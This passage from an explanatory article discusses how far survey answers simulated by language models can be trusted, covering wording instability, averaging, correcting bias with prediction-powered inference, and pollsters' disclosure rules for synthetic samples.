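If answers vary because of noise, new wordings should give about the same average, and the tester can use that average. If they vary because the description fits many people, the percentage giving each answer stays the same under every wording. With an 80/20 split, two draws differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.20 × 0.80), and the tester should keep this variation because it represents real disagreement. If the model represents no attitude, the average depends on which wordings the tester chose, and giving the model a relevant fact hardly changes it. In that case, the best response is to drop the question or ask real people.

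A mixture is likely, and some of the evidence doesn't fit the noise reading. Imel and Qi's models still gave inconsistent probabilities after 80 repetitions. The answers of the two Claude models that Chen and colleagues tested vary too little between runs to fit the second reading. A false stereotype could also give 20% under every wording, so the table has to be compared with real answers to find out whether 20% is right.

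### The defence that people are unstable too

People also change their answers, so inconsistency alone isn't a reason to reject a simulation. In Jenke and King's surveys, 23% of people gave a different answer within minutes.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, respond to this defence by arguing that a simulated person should revise an opinion when the assumptions behind it change. If the Ohio woman opposes the increase because she worries about small shops, she should reconsider when the proposal exempts them. They accept that people hold contradictory views, but say these contradictions have causes, such as mixed loyalties. They ask for what they call "grounded incoherence".

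They described models as too slow to change their opinions, often just paraphrasing an earlier position. That now looks one-sided, because many of the personas in later tests changed their opinions far too easily. The demand for traceable beliefs is still reasonable, and the simulator that Moore and colleagues built on a network of linked beliefs comes close to meeting it. But a prediction can be accurate without simulating anyone's reasoning, as Vivalt's direct forecasts of experiments show. Traceable beliefs matter most to a campaign that wants to know why people would object.

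The defence works only if the simulation matches both the size and the pattern of human instability. Suppose 1,000 people each give their usual answer 87% of the time, so that about 23% answer differently when asked again. Their changes are mostly unrelated and largely cancel out, so total support typically moves by only about 1.5 percentage points. Now suppose reversing the answer scale makes 23% of 1,000 personas switch from opposition to support. The share of changed answers is the same, but support rises by 23 points. A tester should therefore compare the net shift as well as the number of changes, and check that the changes occur on the same questions where people are inconsistent.

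### What averaging can repair

Averaging over wordings reduces the error that differs between wordings and leaves the error they share. With M wordings, the typical error is

√(shared bias² + wording variance / M)

Suppose the simulation overstates support by 8 points on average, and the estimate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points. The typical error is 10 points with one wording, 8.2 with the average of ten, and 8.0 with the average of a hundred. With a hundred wordings, the standard error is 0.6 points, so the campaign would be very confident in a figure that is about 8 points too high.

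Averaging across models has the same weakness if the models make the same mistakes. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė averaged all their models' answers for each employee, the result resembled the human data less than any single model's answers did (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.59 to 0.81). Part of this drop was almost inevitable, because averaging the answers for each person removes much of the variation between people. A campaign that only wants to estimate total support doesn't need that variation, but its estimate would still contain the models' shared bias.

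### Correcting the estimate with real answers

A small human sample can remove the bias. The method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the simulated average for a large group and corrects it using people for whom both real and simulated answers are available:

corrected estimate = average simulated answer in the large group + average of (real answer − simulated answer) in the human sample

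Suppose the campaign simulates 10,000 people from census records, and 50% of them support the increase. It also surveys 400 randomly chosen people and simulates the same 400 from their descriptions. In the survey, 38% support the increase, but in the simulation 49% do. The correction is therefore −11 points, which lowers the estimate from 50% to 39%.

The correction also removes wording effects that all personas share. If a prompt raises simulated support by five points for every persona, the large group comes out at 55% and the 400 at 54%. The correction becomes −16 points, and the estimate is still 39%. This works only if the campaign uses the same prompt for both groups.

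The corrected estimate is unbiased however poor the simulation is, so the reason to include the simulation is precision. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain how much it can add. If the large group is big enough and the predictions are well calibrated, the human sample is worth

effective sample size = n / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in real answers that the simulation predicts. With an R² of 0.10, the 400 interviews are worth 444. With 0.20 they are worth 500, and with 0.40 they are worth 667.

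Wei and Zhu tested this on 83 questions from two large US surveys of opinion and health, with census data for the large group. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier or similar answers increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12% for averages. Language models gave smaller gains. The gains were also generally smaller for opinions than for health, and smaller for relationships between variables than for averages. A simulated public is so inexpensive that it may be worth using, even though it adds only the equivalent of a few extra interviews per hundred real ones.

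Overconfident simulations can make the estimate worse. Suppose half of people support the increase, and the model gives each persona a yes or no that is right 70% of the time. The real answers have a variance of 0.25, but the differences between real and simulated answers have a variance of 0.30. The 400 interviews then give only as much precision as 333 interviews would without the simulation. Multiplying every simulated answer by 0.4 in both parts of the formula lowers the variance to 0.21 and raises the effective sample to 476. The campaign can estimate this factor from the human sample.

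*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applies such corrections to surveys simulated by language models and reports that even a small number of human answers can reduce the bias. It also raises the practical question of whether to use scarce human answers to train the model or to correct its estimates. Answers used for training can't also serve as an independent check in the simple formula above.

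The real answers used for the correction have to come from the population being studied and address the same question as the simulation. Answers about the minimum wage can't correct a simulation about immigration, and correcting the simulated effect of a message requires answers from real people who have read it and from others who haven't. The method corrects averages, not predictions for individuals.

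### Which tests matter for which use

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) argues that researchers should choose their tests according to how they will use the sample. It distinguishes predicting individuals' answers from matching the spread of answers in the population and from reproducing relationships such as differences between age groups. In its test on European attitudes to AI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals best of the four language models, but others sometimes matched the spread of answers better, so no single score would have identified the best model for every purpose. Several models ranked age and education groups roughly correctly on broad attitudes but got the level of those attitudes wrong.

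The table applies this idea to four uses of the minimum-wage simulation.

| Use | What has to be right | Most important tests | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring arguments | The objections are ones people might raise | Several prompts and models; review by people | Little or none |
| Ranking messages | The order of the average effects | Shared templates; bare assertions; irrelevant text; a second model | Real effects of some similar messages |
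| Estimating a population's views | The average and the spread | Rewording; option order; comparison with real answers | A random sample answering the same question |
| Predicting one person | That person's answer | Accuracy on unseen answers; comparison with simple baselines | The person's earlier answers, and a retest |

Unstable answers can help when the campaign is exploring arguments. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) recommends deliberately varying prompts and models when the aim is to generate ideas, because people review the results before using them. A simulated objection about small shops can be useful even if the simulation is badly wrong about how many people share it.

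Ranking messages is a more demanding use, though an error that inflates every effect equally won't change the order. The ranking can be wrong if an error favours one message, for example if simulated respondents tend to agree with whichever text is most assertive. The test with bare assertions can reveal this tendency.

In a population estimate, errors about individuals matter less if they cancel out, but any shared bias shifts the result. A prediction about one person cannot average out errors across people, so the reliability limit applies in full. For such predictions, the model should at least be more accurate than a lookup table of similar people or, for opinion change, a prediction that the person's first answer stays the same.

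Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė consider simulations good enough for pilot studies that need only the direction of an effect. That seems too generous given their own results. The models usually got the direction right when an effect existed, but they also produced effects where the human data showed none, and a researcher running a pilot doesn't know whether a simulated effect is real.

Lin's framework sets a stricter standard for claiming that a model simulates people. The model has to reproduce human answers or experimental effects, and keep doing so when the prompt format, task design or comparison population changes. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to choose their measures and thresholds before relying on a simulation, but don't set a universal pass mark.

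### What users of synthetic samples have to disclose

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main US professional body for pollsters, added rules on synthetic respondents in June 2026. Under *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), simulated respondents are not "participants", and researchers should not use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data that AI has created. When they release results, they have to disclose:

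- that a sample is AI-generated, or that it mixes simulated and real respondents
- how they generated the simulated answers
- how many human answers they collected from each source
- what tasks the AI performed, and how people checked its output
- the limitations of the AI tools

In their report for an AAPOR task force, Rothschild and colleagues also recommend a longer list of details to report for studies that others may want to reproduce, including the model version, dates of use, settings, prompts and known biases. They advise against reporting the number of AI instances because such counts are ambiguous and a poor guide to data quality. Their sample statement for a synthetic study nevertheless includes a count of 500 synthetic responses. More usefully, it also includes a warning that synthetic responses can't be used to calculate a margin of error.

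The international code for market and opinion research has similar rules. Its 2025 edition requires researchers to disclose the role of AI and the extent of human oversight, and to tell the public when published results use synthetic data, according to Research World's *Why The ICC/Esomar Code Will Matter More Than Ever In 2026*.

These rules make it harder to pass off a simulation as a poll, but AAPOR's required disclosures don't specifically include the results of stability tests. A campaign could comply by stating that staff had reviewed the output, without mentioning that support rose by 20 points when the answer options were reversed. A more informative statement would give the range of estimates across wordings, how much they vary between identical runs, and how far they are from real people's answers to the same question.
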